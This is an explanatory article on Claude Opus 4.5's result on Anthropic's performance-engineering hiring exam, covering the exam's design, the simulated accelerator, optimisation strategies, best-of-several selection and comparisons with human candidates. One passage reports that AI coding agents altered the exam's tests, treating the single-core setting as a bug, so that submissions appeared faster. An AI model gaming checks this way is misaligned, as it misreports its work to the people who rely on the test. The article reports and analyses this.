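# Claude Opus 4.5's score on Anthropic's performance engineering hiring exam

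## What the exam asks candidates to do

On 24 November 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored higher than any human candidate on the company's take-home exam for prospective performance engineers. The model worked within the exam's two-hour limit, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*.

Performance engineering means making programs run faster on given hardware. At an AI company, the most important hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for the huge amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run models. Much of the job is writing and tuning kernels, small programs that each do one heavy computation on an accelerator. The sample projects in Anthropic's job advert *TPU Kernel Engineer* include debugging kernels at the level of single machine instructions and building quantitative models of how a system performs. Anthropic's advert *Performance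 Engineer, GPU* also lists work on a much larger scale, such as planning how the machines in a big cluster exchange data.

Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team, designed the exam in late 2023, when the company was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had secured new clusters of GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators) and was expecting a large cluster of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it had too few engineers to get the most out of them. A call for applicants on Twitter brought in more promising people than the team could interview. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Hume describes spending two weeks building a test to find the best of them more efficiently.

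### Design goals and the first two versions

Take-home exams have a poor reputation among engineers, and Hume thought they deserved it because most pose generic problems that bore good candidates and filter badly. But the format had advantages over a live interview. Someone who optimizes a program first has to understand it, and may need to build a debugging tool before changing anything. A 50-minute interview leaves little time for that. At home, candidates also work in their own editor, with nobody watching.

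Hume wanted a problem that resembled the real job and that a capable engineer could solve without specialist knowledge. It should not depend on a single insight, because luck would then matter too much. It should produce a wide range of scores and have enough depth that even strong candidates would not finish. Hume also wanted it to be fun, and apparently it was, because many people kept working after their time ran out. Some of the best submissions made without a time limit contained miniature compilers, programs that arrange the instructions automatically.

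Candidates may use AI tools, which is an exception to Anthropic's general rule. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to do take-home assessments without Claude unless the company indicates otherwise. Hume allowed the tools because engineers use them on the job, and thought a problem lasting several hours would be too long for a model to solve completely, so candidates would still have to show their own skill. A human score on this exam may therefore come from a person working with a model.

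Version 1, in use from early 2024, gave candidates four hours. The imaginary chip had several cores, or processors that work side by side, but the starting code did everything in sequence. Candidates first had to find a bug planted in the code. They then spread the work over the cores as a warm-up, and after that chose which of the chip's other forms of parallelism to use.

Hume replaced this version in 2025, after Claude Opus 4 outperformed most applicants on it. The problem had more depth than anyone could explore in four hours, so Hume looked for the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. Version 2 has a single core, cleaner starting code and some extra machine features. It puts more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and volume of code. The time limit fell to two hours because candidates had trouble finding a free half-day, which was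 delaying hiring by weeks.

A candidate's score is the number of cycles, or ticks of the chip's clock, that their code takes, and lower is better. In version 2, the exam that Claude Opus 4.5 took, the starting code takes 18,532 cycles, according to the notes that accompany the exam's public release (Anthropic, 2026). The public release goes back to the slowest starting code, which takes 147,734 cycles. Final scores on the two are comparable because both use the same machine.

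### The simulated accelerator

The candidate's code runs on a simulated accelerator, which Hume wrote in Python with characteristics similar to a TPU's. The candidate rewrites one function, which produces the complete list of instructions for the simulated chip. The simulator executes the list and counts the cycles. The time the function takes to produce the list does not matter.

Two features of the chip make large speedups possible. One is the vector instruction, which applies the same operation to eight numbers at once. To add eight pairs of numbers a program needs eight ordinary ("scalar") instructions, or one vector instruction. The other is that the chip has several execution units, and all of them can work in the same cycle. In many processors the hardware decides while the program runs which instructions can go together. Here that job falls to the programmer, who packs instructions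 into bundles, one bundle per cycle, as the kernel engineer trirpi explains in a walkthrough of the simulator's code. Each kind of unit has a fixed number of slots in a bundle:

| Unit | Slots per cycle | What one slot does |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar arithmetic | 12 | one operation on single numbers |
| Vector arithmetic | 6 | one operation on eight numbers at once |
| Load | 2 | copies data from main memory into scratch memory |
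| Store | 2 | copies data from scratch memory back to main memory |
| Flow | 1 | a jump, or a choice between two values |

So a full bundle does 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 arithmetic operations in one cycle. The slowest starting code puts only one operation in each bundle.

Filling the slots is hard because an instruction cannot use a result that another instruction produces in the same cycle. Baidya gives an example in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1*. A typical stage of the calculation adds a constant to a number, shifts the digits of the same number, and combines the two results. The addition and the shift can run in the same cycle, but the combination has to wait for the next one. A program that follows one number through the whole calculation leaves most of the chip idle, so a good program works on many numbers at once, at different stages.

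The arithmetic units can only reach scratch memory, a small, fast store that holds 1,536 numbers, while the problem's data starts out in main memory. A laptop's processor automatically keeps recently used data in fast memory, but on this chip the programmer decides what to bring in, where to put it and when to overwrite it. A load slot can fetch one number from any address or eight numbers from adjacent addresses. Much of the exam's difficulty comes from its inability to fetch eight numbers from scattered addresses.

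### The tree and its arithmetic

The task is to send 256 numbers through a binary tree, a branching structure in which each node leads to two nodes below it. This tree has eleven levels and 2,047 nodes, each holding a random number. Every input starts at the top and takes 16 steps. At each step the program

1. reads the number at the input's current node;
2. combines it with the input, bit by bit;
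3. hashes the result, which means scrambling it by a fixed recipe of six stages;
4. moves the input to the left branch if the scrambled number is even and to the right if it is odd.

After the eleventh step, an input has passed the bottom level, so it returns to the top for its remaining five steps. The inputs don't affect one another, so a program can process them in any order. But an input can't take its next step until its hash is complete, because the hash determines where it goes.

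Hume took the idea from a classic machine learning problem, running decision trees on vector hardware. Hume kept neural networks out of the task because most performance engineers had not yet worked on them.

There are 256 × 16 = 4,096 steps. As written, the hash takes 18 operations per step, or 73,728 in total. At one operation per cycle, hashing takes about half of the slowest starting code's 147,734 cycles. Vector instructions and fuller bundles quickly reduce the cycles spent on hashing, and then something else limits the speed.

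Each of the 4,096 steps needs the number at one node. After the first few levels, the inputs have scattered across the tree, so a group of eight inputs needs eight separate loads. At two loads per cycle, 4,096 loads take at least 2,048 cycles, however well the program packs everything else. In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, sambhavg (2026) first wrote a program that loaded every node this way, and it took 2,107 cycles, just above this minimum.

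Candidates can get past the apparent limit set by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can load data, although Hume reports that most come to believe they can't. The best human result within two hours was about 1,790 cycles, which is too few for 4,096 separate loads, so that candidate must have found a way to avoid some of them.

A program can get around the limit by using the shape of the tree. On the first step all 256 inputs are at the same node, so one load serves them all. On the second step they are at one of two nodes, then at one of four, then at one of eight. A program can load the numbers at these 15 nodes once and keep them in scratch memory. The chip cannot use a number in scratch memory as an address within scratch memory, so the program cannot look up an input's node there directly. Instead, it can use the select instruction, which takes two values and a condition and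 keeps one of the values. The vector form does this for eight inputs at once. Choosing between two nodes takes one select, choosing among four takes three (one for each pair, then one between the two results), and choosing among eight takes seven.

The 256 inputs form 32 groups of eight. The inputs visit each of the top five levels twice because they return to the top after step eleven.

| Tree level | Nodes | Visits | Loads, if the program fetches each node | Selects, if it chooses among stored nodes |
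|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 1 | 2 | 512 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 512 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 512 | 192 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 512 | 448 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 512 | 960 |
| 6 to 11 | 32 to 1,024 | 1 each | 1,536 in all | too many to be useful |

If a program handles the top four levels with selects, it saves 2,048 loads. The other 2,048 take 1,024 cycles, half the old limit. The program then needs 704 selects, which fit into those 1,024 cycles because the chip has one flow slot per cycle. Using selects for the whole fifth level as well would be a mistake, because the loads would then take only 768 cycles but the selects would take 1,664.

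Replacing some of the lookups in the fifth level can still save time. If the condition is 0 or 1, choosing between *a* and *b* is the same as computing *b* + condition × (*a* − *b*), so the arithmetic units can do some of the choosing. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* (2026), an essay on the programming blog Corsix, puts the number of group lookups worth replacing at more than 280 out of 512, including 256 in the top four levels.

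Once the loads take only 1,024 cycles, arithmetic becomes the tighter constraint. sambhavg estimated how long it takes by counting operations per step. Three of the six hash stages have the form *a* + *c* + *a* × 2ⁿ, which equals *a* × (2ⁿ + 1) + *c*, and the chip has a vector instruction that multiplies and adds in a single operation. Those three stages take one operation each instead of three, so the hash falls from 18 operations to 12. Combining the input with the node's number adds one more, and working out the next position adds three. The total is 16 operations for each of the 4,096 steps, or 65,536 operations, which take about 1,092 cycles at 60 per cycle.

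This figure holds only for that way of computing. It includes calculating a next position after every step, for example, although every input returns to the top after the eleventh step and no next position is needed after the sixteenth. Dropping those two calculations saves about 26 cycles. Other changes save more, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a public leaderboard that lists a run of 999 cycles. Nobody has published a proof of the lowest possible count.

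Real programs also fall short of such estimates because loads, selects and arithmetic have to be available in the right proportion in nearly every cycle, and scratch memory has to hold all the half-finished work. When sambhavg's program began using selects on the fourth level, it needed scratch memory for at least 1,900 numbers, but the chip has room for only 1,536. Once the program was reordered to list all 16 steps for one group of inputs before going on to the next, it fitted and ran in 1,548 cycles, though sambhavg calls this a lucky coincidence rather than a result of planning.

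### What a score measures

To get a low cycle count, a candidate has to understand an unfamiliar machine, then repeatedly find which resource is limiting the program and know or invent a way to relieve it. Because the exam has a two-hour limit, the result also depends on reading speed. Hume says people typically spend about half the time understanding the problem before they optimize anything.

There is limited published evidence that the exam predicts good work on the job. Hume calls it predictive, citing individual cases. One applicant from the first Twitter batch scored far above everyone else, and after joining immediately began optimizing kernels and found a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. About 1,000 candidates took the exam over the following year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. Several of the team's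 best performers came straight from undergraduate study, with little besides their exam results to recommend them.

These are good reasons for Anthropic to have kept using the exam. But Hume gives no correlation between exam scores and later performance, and even a correlation would cover only the people Anthropic hired, since no one knows how the low scorers would have done. Also, for most of that year and a half the exam was version 1, which gave candidates four hours and included a planted bug. Hume says little about version 2 except that it served the team well for several months.

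The exam leaves out several parts of performance engineering. The task has a fixed size, known in advance, so a program can get full marks even if it is useless for any other tree. There is only one core, while the advertised jobs include coordinating large clusters. The Corsix essay, which assesses the exam as a test for compiler engineers, lists further omissions at the level of the chip. The program needs no control flow, meaning branches or loops that depend on the data. Every instruction takes exactly one cycle, while on real hardware delays vary and a good schedule has to allow for them. There are also no cache effects, which are slowdowns that occur when data is not in the processor's fast local memory.

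Anthropic says the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years. Hume describes the team's present work as hard debugging, systems design, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying code written by Claude, which makes the job differ even more from the exam. Hume knows of no objective way to test these skills without a lot of time or shared context.

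Still, the essay calls the exam an "OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work. The machine is fictitious, but chips that rely on software to pack instructions are more common in AI than many people realize, and compiler engineers do face the problem of choosing instructions while also scheduling them. The essay's main criticism is that the puzzle is better with unlimited time than as a two-hour exam.

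## Anthropic's own runs and the people it compared them with

Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two-hour limit. In a footnote, the company said this result used parallel test-time compute, which means running the model on the same task several times and choosing from the results. It also said that without a time limit, the model "matched the best-ever human candidate" when it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run programs.

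Anthropic therefore picked the record result from several attempts. The announcement gives neither the number of attempts nor any cycle counts. Its general note on methods describes scores averaged over five trials, which can't apply to a result chosen this way. The note refers readers to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) for details, but the card's table of contents has no entry for the exam. The cycle counts came out two months later, in Hume's article and in the notes to the public release.

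### Why several attempts beat one

A model can use more computing power on a problem by reasoning for longer in a single attempt, or by making many separate attempts from which one is then chosen. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes choosing the most common answer, or having a second model judge the attempts, when the right answer isn't known. With a scoring model and the computing power of 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

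Choosing among several attempts is often the weak point. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model made eight attempts at each of a set of software repairs. At least one attempt was correct for 60.7 percent of the problems, but the system picked a correct one for only 50.5 percent.

The exam avoids this loss because a script can run every attempt and keep the fastest program that works. The simulator counts cycles, and a test checks the output.

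As an invented example of how much that can help, suppose one attempt in five beats the human record. Eight independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. At least one would therefore beat the record about 83 percent of the time, even though the model is no better and its typical attempt still falls short.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gain from taking the best of *N* independent attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they vary), the expected best score is μ + σ*a*, where *a* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. For large *N*, *a* is roughly √(2 ln *N*), which grows very slowly.

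Lower scores are better on the exam, so the gain from repeated attempts is subtracted from the mean. As another invented example, suppose a model's attempts average 1,800 cycles with a standard deviation of 100. The best of eight attempts would average about 1,658 cycles, and the best of 100 about 1,549. The first eight attempts therefore lower the average best result by 142 cycles, and the next 92 lower it by only 109 more. Wang and colleagues found similarly diminishing gains on twelve long tasks with automatic scoring, three of them in GPU kernel optimization. Fifty agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the gain that 100 agents did.

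How much selection raised Claude Opus 4.5's score therefore depends on how widely its attempts varied, and neither the announcement nor Hume's article gives the spread. Results from other models don't settle the question, because some vary much more than others. The fairly small model that Wang and colleagues mainly used had standard deviations between 42 and 98 percent of its mean score on the three kernel tasks. GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, varied little from run to run across their tasks, so running it more often added little.

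The comparison may be unfair because a model can make several attempts at once, while a candidate gets only one. Eight parallel attempts can finish in two hours by the clock but amount to sixteen hours of work. But the human record is also a selected score, since it is the best result among everyone who took the exam. Anthropic was comparing the best of an unknown number of runs with the best of an unknown number of people. That is a reasonable way to find out what the company can get from the model in two hours, but it doesn't show how a typical run would compare with the top candidate. The closest evidence on that is a session that Hume watched.

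### The Claude Code session and the harness

Hume writes that by May 2025, more than half of the people taking version 1 would have done better if they had handed the whole exam to Claude Code, which was then running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 wrote a faster program than almost all humans had managed in four hours, so Hume replaced the exam.

Hume then gave version 2 to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and watched it work for two hours. The model removed the first bottlenecks, made all the common small optimizations and reached Anthropic's passing score in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded that memory bandwidth prevented any further speedup. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and after thinking for a while it found a way around the limit and continued debugging and tuning. After two hours, it had matched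 the best human score for that time.

Hume's hint was only a number, but the model could infer from it that some tree node fetches were unnecessary, because a program that fetches every node separately needs at least 2,048 cycles. The model still had to work out which fetches to eliminate and how. Hume doesn't mention giving candidates the same help. Without the hint, the session would presumably have ended at the count the model had reached when it stopped, which Hume does not report. Unguided runs can end much higher. In myahio's forum thread *Anthropic's original take home assignment open sourced* (2026), one commenter got 4,973 cycles from a single Claude Opus 4.5 run that started from the slowest code.

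The premature stop is also some evidence against a simpler explanation of the score, that the model had seen solutions in training. A model that had memorized a good solution would probably not have stopped where newcomers give up. The explanation is still plausible, because candidates could use AI tools on the exam and, according to the Anthropic system card, the training data included material from Claude users who had agreed to share it. Hume does not discuss the possibility for version 2.

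To test the model more rigorously, Hume's team also ran it in an internal harness, software that manages a model's work on a task and can run the task many times. Anthropic published the following results alongside the exam, all for version 2. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Model and conditions | Cycles | Distance from the 2,048-cycle load limit | Tree levels with fewer loads, at least |
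|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 | 116 above | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual Claude Code session | 1,790 | 258 below | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 | 469 below | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours of test-time compute | 1,548 | 500 below | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 | 561 below | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | 685 below | 3 |

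Fetching the nodes of any one of the top five levels separately takes 256 cycles. The smallest number of levels on which a program must have saved loads is therefore its distance below the limit divided by 256, rounded up. A program that runs in 1,790 cycles must have saved loads on more than one level, because sharing a single load at the top of the tree would still leave loads that take 1,792 cycles.

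The announced record is presumably the model's score of 1,579 after two hours in the harness. That is about 12 percent below the best two-hour human score of about 1,790.

The harness clearly mattered. In the same two hours, Claude Opus 4.5's score was 211 cycles better with the harness than in the casual session, and with enough extra time in the harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.5's two-hour score. But the harness could not always make up for a weaker model. Claude Opus 4 was still above the load limit after many hours, so Claude Opus 4.5's score apparently did not come from repeated attempts alone.

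Extra time brought smaller returns after the first two hours, with another nine and a half hours saving 92 cycles. Anthropic improved the harness after the launch, and the count fell by another 124 cycles. Hume calls the improvement generic, which presumably means the changes were not specific to this exam.

Hume says little about how the harness works. It may run separate attempts and keep the best, or it may let later attempts build on earlier ones, which would explain why scores kept improving for so long. Hume also doesn't say whether the instructions gave the model a target cycle count, the same hint it had in the casual session. If they didn't, at least one attempt got past the memory limit without help.

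### Two accounts of the tie

The announcement's footnote and Hume's article both say that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, matched the best human, but under different conditions. In the footnote, the model had no time limit and matched the "best-ever human candidate". In Hume's account, it took no more than two hours to match the best score anyone had achieved in two hours. Hume adds that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had produced, even with extensive test-time compute. The notes to the public release say the same, though Anthropic declines to give the figure there.

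The two accounts contradict each other if "best-ever" in the footnote covers people who had unlimited time. Readers of the launch coverage could easily have taken the phrase that way. VentureBeat reported both halves of the footnote and wrote that without a time limit the model had matched the best-ever candidate.

Anthropic more likely meant the best score under exam conditions. The footnote would then mean that the model tied the two-hour record in a session with no time limit. This fits Hume's account if the model happened to need no more than two hours, or if the footnote refers to a different session.

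Hume's version deserves more weight because Hume watched the session and reports the model's mistake, the hint and the final count. Hume also admits that people were still ahead without a time limit, which did nothing to promote the product. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread that myahio started provides weak outside support. The commenter, who had taken the exam while interviewing, reported reaching 1,112 cycles after a week's worth of evenings, mostly by hand and before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. That is 251 cycles below the best run in Anthropic's table.

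In both accounts, Claude Opus 4.5 working in Claude Code tied with the best two-hour candidate, and according to Hume's account it had a hint from someone who knew what was possible. It beat that candidate in the harness, where the result was chosen from several attempts. Neither account describes a single unaided run that beat every candidate.

### The human baseline

Any claim that a model beats people depends on who the people were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should report about such a human baseline. The report should include how many people took part, what qualified them and how the company found them. It should also include statistics on the scores, with margins of uncertainty, the time, tools and incentives that people had, and any differences from the model's test. The standard is for tests of dangerous chemical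 and biological capabilities, so Anthropic had no obligation to follow it in a product announcement. But its requirements for baselines are general, and McCaslin and colleagues expect much of the standard to carry over to other fields.

"Any human candidate ever" presumably means anyone who took version 2 of the exam in the months before Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Hume doesn't say how many people that was. More than 1,000 candidates had completed the exam by January 2026, but most of them probably took version 1, which had a different time limit and ran on a different machine, so their cycle counts are not comparable with the model's.

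Anthropic has published only the best human score for version 2, 1,790 cycles, with no average or distribution, so readers cannot tell whether one exceptional person reached it or a dozen others came close. A cluster of scores near the top would suggest that this is about as much as people can do in two hours, while an isolated score would suggest that a slightly larger group might have produced a better one. McCaslin and colleagues consider the mean and the maximum the most informative figures in most cases, and want comparable ones for people and models. Anthropic gave no average for the model either. It did disclose that it had selected among the model's attempts, which meets part of the standard's minimum for describing how a company ran its model, but full marks would also require it to disclose the limits on computing resources.

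According to Hume, the person with the best two-hour score had "made heavy use of Claude 4 with steering". Claude Opus 4.5 therefore beat a record set by a person working with an earlier Claude model. That record was probably harder to beat than an unaided score would have been, so the person's use of Claude doesn't weaken the claim that the new model is good at the task. But it makes the comparison weak evidence of what people can do on their own.

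It also gives a rough idea of what the person contributed. Working alone in the harness, Claude Opus 4 got no lower than 2,164 cycles after many hours. With the top candidate directing it, Claude 4 reached about 1,790 cycles in two hours. Hume doesn't specify which Claude 4 model the candidate used, and one case proves little, but the obvious explanation is that the person saw a way past the memory limit or pushed the model to look for one. Hume did something similar with Claude Opus 4.5 by giving it a single number.

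Other tests allow human participants different amounts of AI help. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, participants could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of choosing and interpreting experiments, experts had a coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That rule suits a study meant to isolate a human skill. Anthropic had good reason to allow AI tools in a hiring exam, but it should have mentioned this in the announcement.

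The time limit also favors the model, because Claude works fast and people need about half of the two hours just to understand the problem. Hume considered keeping version 2 and asking candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code alone, but worried that they would always lag behind the model, understanding its work only afterwards, and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

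Still, the exam has a better comparison group than most AI tests. Few tests of agents have a baseline of people working without AI, as *AppSci-Bench* points out, and its own baseline has only two people per task. *TasteVal* had 24 well-qualified experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it spread them over several tasks and guaranteed only two for each.

The number of people tested matters especially when the claim is about beating the best of them. On a bell curve, the better of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. If even 100 candidates took version 2, outscoring all of them was much harder than outscoring two hired experts. Another strength of the comparison is that Anthropic's candidates were motivated, because they were trying to get a job. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people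 without good incentives may set an artificially low baseline, and their model example offers bonuses of up to $200 for high scores.

The candidates' skill is harder to judge. They had chosen to apply for a demanding specialist role, but Anthropic hasn't published their qualifications. The comparison left out people who already worked at Anthropic or were happy in other jobs. On version 3, the puzzle exam that replaced version 2, one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate had by January 2026.

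## Longer time limits: public attempts and comparisons with experts

The two-hour limit favors fast workers, so a fair comparison of people and models also needs results without that limit. In January 2026, Hume wrote that human experts still had the advantage "at sufficiently long time horizons". Partly for that reason, Anthropic released the exam as an open challenge.

### The public release and its invalid entries

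The public exam starts from the slowest code and has no time limit. Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude Opus 4.5's best count at launch, to send in their code, ideally with a résumé. The company kept the best human count secret, so outsiders couldn't check how far ahead of the model people were.

Every submission below 1,300 cycles that Anthropic received on the first day was invalid, because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic gives an example of how this can happen. The simulator's code supports several cores, but the exam deliberately sets their number to one. A model writes a program that spreads the work over several cores. When the program gets no faster, the model looks for a bug, finds the setting and changes it as if it were the bug. The cycle count then drops because the simulated chip has more cores than the exam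 allows.

Each of these steps looks like ordinary debugging, and the people who submitted the programs may not have realized that anything was wrong. Anthropic's setup may also have made such edits easier at first. Until 21 January 2026, when Anthropic replaced a link in the tests folder with a separate copy of the simulator, editing the simulator would presumably have changed the test too.

Letting a script pick the fastest attempt is risky if the model can change the test. Even if the model tampers with the test in only one attempt out of fifty, that attempt will probably have the lowest cycle count, and the script will select it. Anthropic now advises people to tell their AI agents not to change the tests folder and, before submitting, to run a command that lists any changes to it. According to *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a person who reads the submissions can easily spot the cheats.

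This doubt applies less to Claude Opus 4.5's own results, because Hume watched one of the sessions and outsiders have since reached lower counts with valid programs.

A community leaderboard, now hosted by the investment firm Paradigm, prevents entrants from tampering with the judging program. Their code runs only to produce the list of instructions. The judge removes anything that isn't a permitted instruction and runs the list on its own simulator, so changing the number of cores in a submission has no effect. It also repeats the test on nine new sets of random data and counts the worst result, so entrants can't improve their score by searching for a favorable random tree.

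### From 2,107 to 1,218 cycles

sambhavg published a valid solution on 9 February 2026 and explained how it came about. The first step was to write a small compiler. It works out which operations depend on which others, then goes through the program cycle by cycle, filling free slots with any operation whose inputs are ready. Most of the later gains came from giving this compiler a better mix of work to pack.

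| Change | Cycles | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| First working version, which fetches every node separately | 2,107 | |
| Load the top node once and share it | 1,860 | 247 |
| Use selects on the second level | 1,722 | 138 |
| Use selects on the third level | 1,655 | 67 |
| Use selects on the fourth level (too big for scratch memory) | 1,620 | 35 |
| List the work group by group, so that it fits | 1,548 | 72 |
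| Shorten the start-up phase | 1,498 | 50 |
| Give vector work to the idle scalar slots | 1,240 | 258 |
| Reorder the last four groups | 1,218 | 22 |

Sharing the top node saved nearly all of the 256 cycles its loads had taken, but sharing the fourth level, which had just as many loads, saved only 35. The compiler was sending all the groups through the early levels together, so the load slots were idle for long stretches and then became the bottleneck again.

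The largest single gain came from using the 12 scalar slots, which had been idle. Eight of them can do the work of one vector operation, and the other four can do half of another, with the rest scheduled by the compiler for the next cycle. This raises the chip's capacity from 6 vector operations per cycle to 7.5, or by 25 percent. At best, that would have cut the program from 1,498 cycles to about 1,200, and it got to 1,240.

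The finished program was 145 cycles faster than Claude Opus 4.5's best run and also worked on six smaller versions of the problem. sambhavg doesn't say how long the work took or whether an AI tool helped. Baidya reports that the programmer George Hotz also beat Claude's best early on, reaching 1,340 cycles by adapting the compiler of tinygrad, a machine learning framework. Together with the 1,112 cycles a former candidate reported reaching mostly by hand, these results make Hume's statement credible for January 2026.

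### Later models

Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents working together soon took the lead from the former candidate by a small margin, reaching 1,103 cycles in *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A single agent reached 1,350. None of the agents had internet access. The four shared a folder of past attempts, notes and reusable tools, and the software prompted them to reconsider their approach when progress stalled. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, though, because the four agents tested 596 programs and the single agent tested only 56.

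More time helped models little in a more rigid harness. OpenEvolve repeatedly picks earlier programs by fixed rules and prompts a model to change them. Qu and colleagues found that with Claude Opus 4.6, it got no lower than 2,740 cycles after 363 tests. In the blog post *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in 15 rounds, and another 30 rounds over two hours saved only four more cycles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no progress in 20 rounds of the same setup, although it had reached 1,548 cycles in Anthropic's harness from faster starting code.

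Paradigm lists several undated reference runs by newer models. The lowest model score comes from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took turns on the same files. The researchers had noticed that agents working alone on machine learning tasks wrote shorter responses and progressed more slowly as the hours passed. So on the exam, each model handed over after at most three accepted submissions, and the other continued from the saved work with a fresh context.

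| Entry | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, a Chinese model | one three-hour session | 1,990 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours of repeated work | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one three-hour session | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | one four-hour session | 999 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in turns | 34 hours 33 minutes into a 48-hour run | 878 |
| Leader of the public leaderboard | best score as of 8 October 2026 | 864 |

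In three hours, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 15 cycles of the result Claude Opus 4.5 reached after many hours in Anthropic's improved harness. In a four-hour session, Claude Fable 5 then achieved a result 113 cycles better than the one the former candidate had reached by working evenings for a week.

All the model scores in the table are from single runs. Paradigm warns that its reference runs may not be reproducible, and Li and colleagues describe theirs as a selected run. Li and colleagues also used a different judge from the leaderboard's, so their score of 878 cycles is unofficial. It would have tied for tenth place, and the top ten scores were within 14 cycles of one another. Either there is little left to gain, or the leading entrants have written much the same program.

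The leading program, at 864, could be a person's work, a model's, or a mixture, so 864 can't be read as the human record. Paradigm counts 650 players and 11,757 runs on the exam, and nothing requires the players to work without AI. Paradigm lets programs submit entries directly and lets an AI agent manage the access key. Baidya reports that when someone at the firm first shared a leaderboard, they recommended the exam as a test of "AI tool proficiency".

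The models' scores have a similar problem, because sambhavg's walkthrough and other solutions have been public since early 2026 and later models may have seen them in training. The evaluation group METR (2026) warns that a model which knows later solutions to a problem, from training or the internet, will look more capable than it would on a new problem. Qu and colleagues cut off internet access, which prevents a model from looking up solutions during the run but not from using ones it has already learned.

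So Hume's statement was probably right when it appeared but may well be out of date. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the best human count and how the person achieved it. If that count is above 999, Claude Fable 5 has already beaten it in four hours.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Testing models and people at several time limits is a better design than the exam's because it shows the point at which one overtakes the other. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The models of the time outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had longer.

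METR suggests that models stall because they can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then stop improving, while people go on to find the rest. A model that can outdo a person for $1,000 therefore won't necessarily double its gain with another $1,000. Claude Opus 4.5's results on the exam fit this pattern, with most of the gain in the first two hours.

In July 2026 METR reported the same pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its agents started from a program that contributors had already cut to about 86 seconds of training time. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, worth very roughly $2,500. The best agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, but people were better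 value once spending passed about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements.

The starting point probably matters a great deal. The exam begins with slow code, on which every standard technique still works, whereas the speedrun's contributors had used up the obvious ideas long before METR tested its agents. People's advantage should therefore show up sooner in the speedrun. But METR's cost estimate is rough, and stronger models have come out since.

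*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, covers one of those newer models, Claude Opus 5.5. It consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Experts and models each get up to 40 hours on a single H100 GPU, within 120 hours of elapsed time. The person or model being tested designs an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the result. This lets readers compare judgment about experiments separately from programming skill, whereas the hiring exam tests both together.

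Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure, the compute multiplier, is how many times faster the stronger of two runs reached the weaker one's final score. If the expert finishes the 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123.

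Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every candidate on the two-hour exam, but it was far behind experts at planning experiments over days. On a subset of four tasks its multiplier was 0.14, meaning that the best expert needed only about a seventh of the model's computing time to match the model's final score.

*TasteVal* also avoids two of the leaderboard's problems. The tasks are unpublished, so models can't have learned the solutions from public write-ups. An AI auditor also examined every submission for cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn then checked the ones it flagged. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

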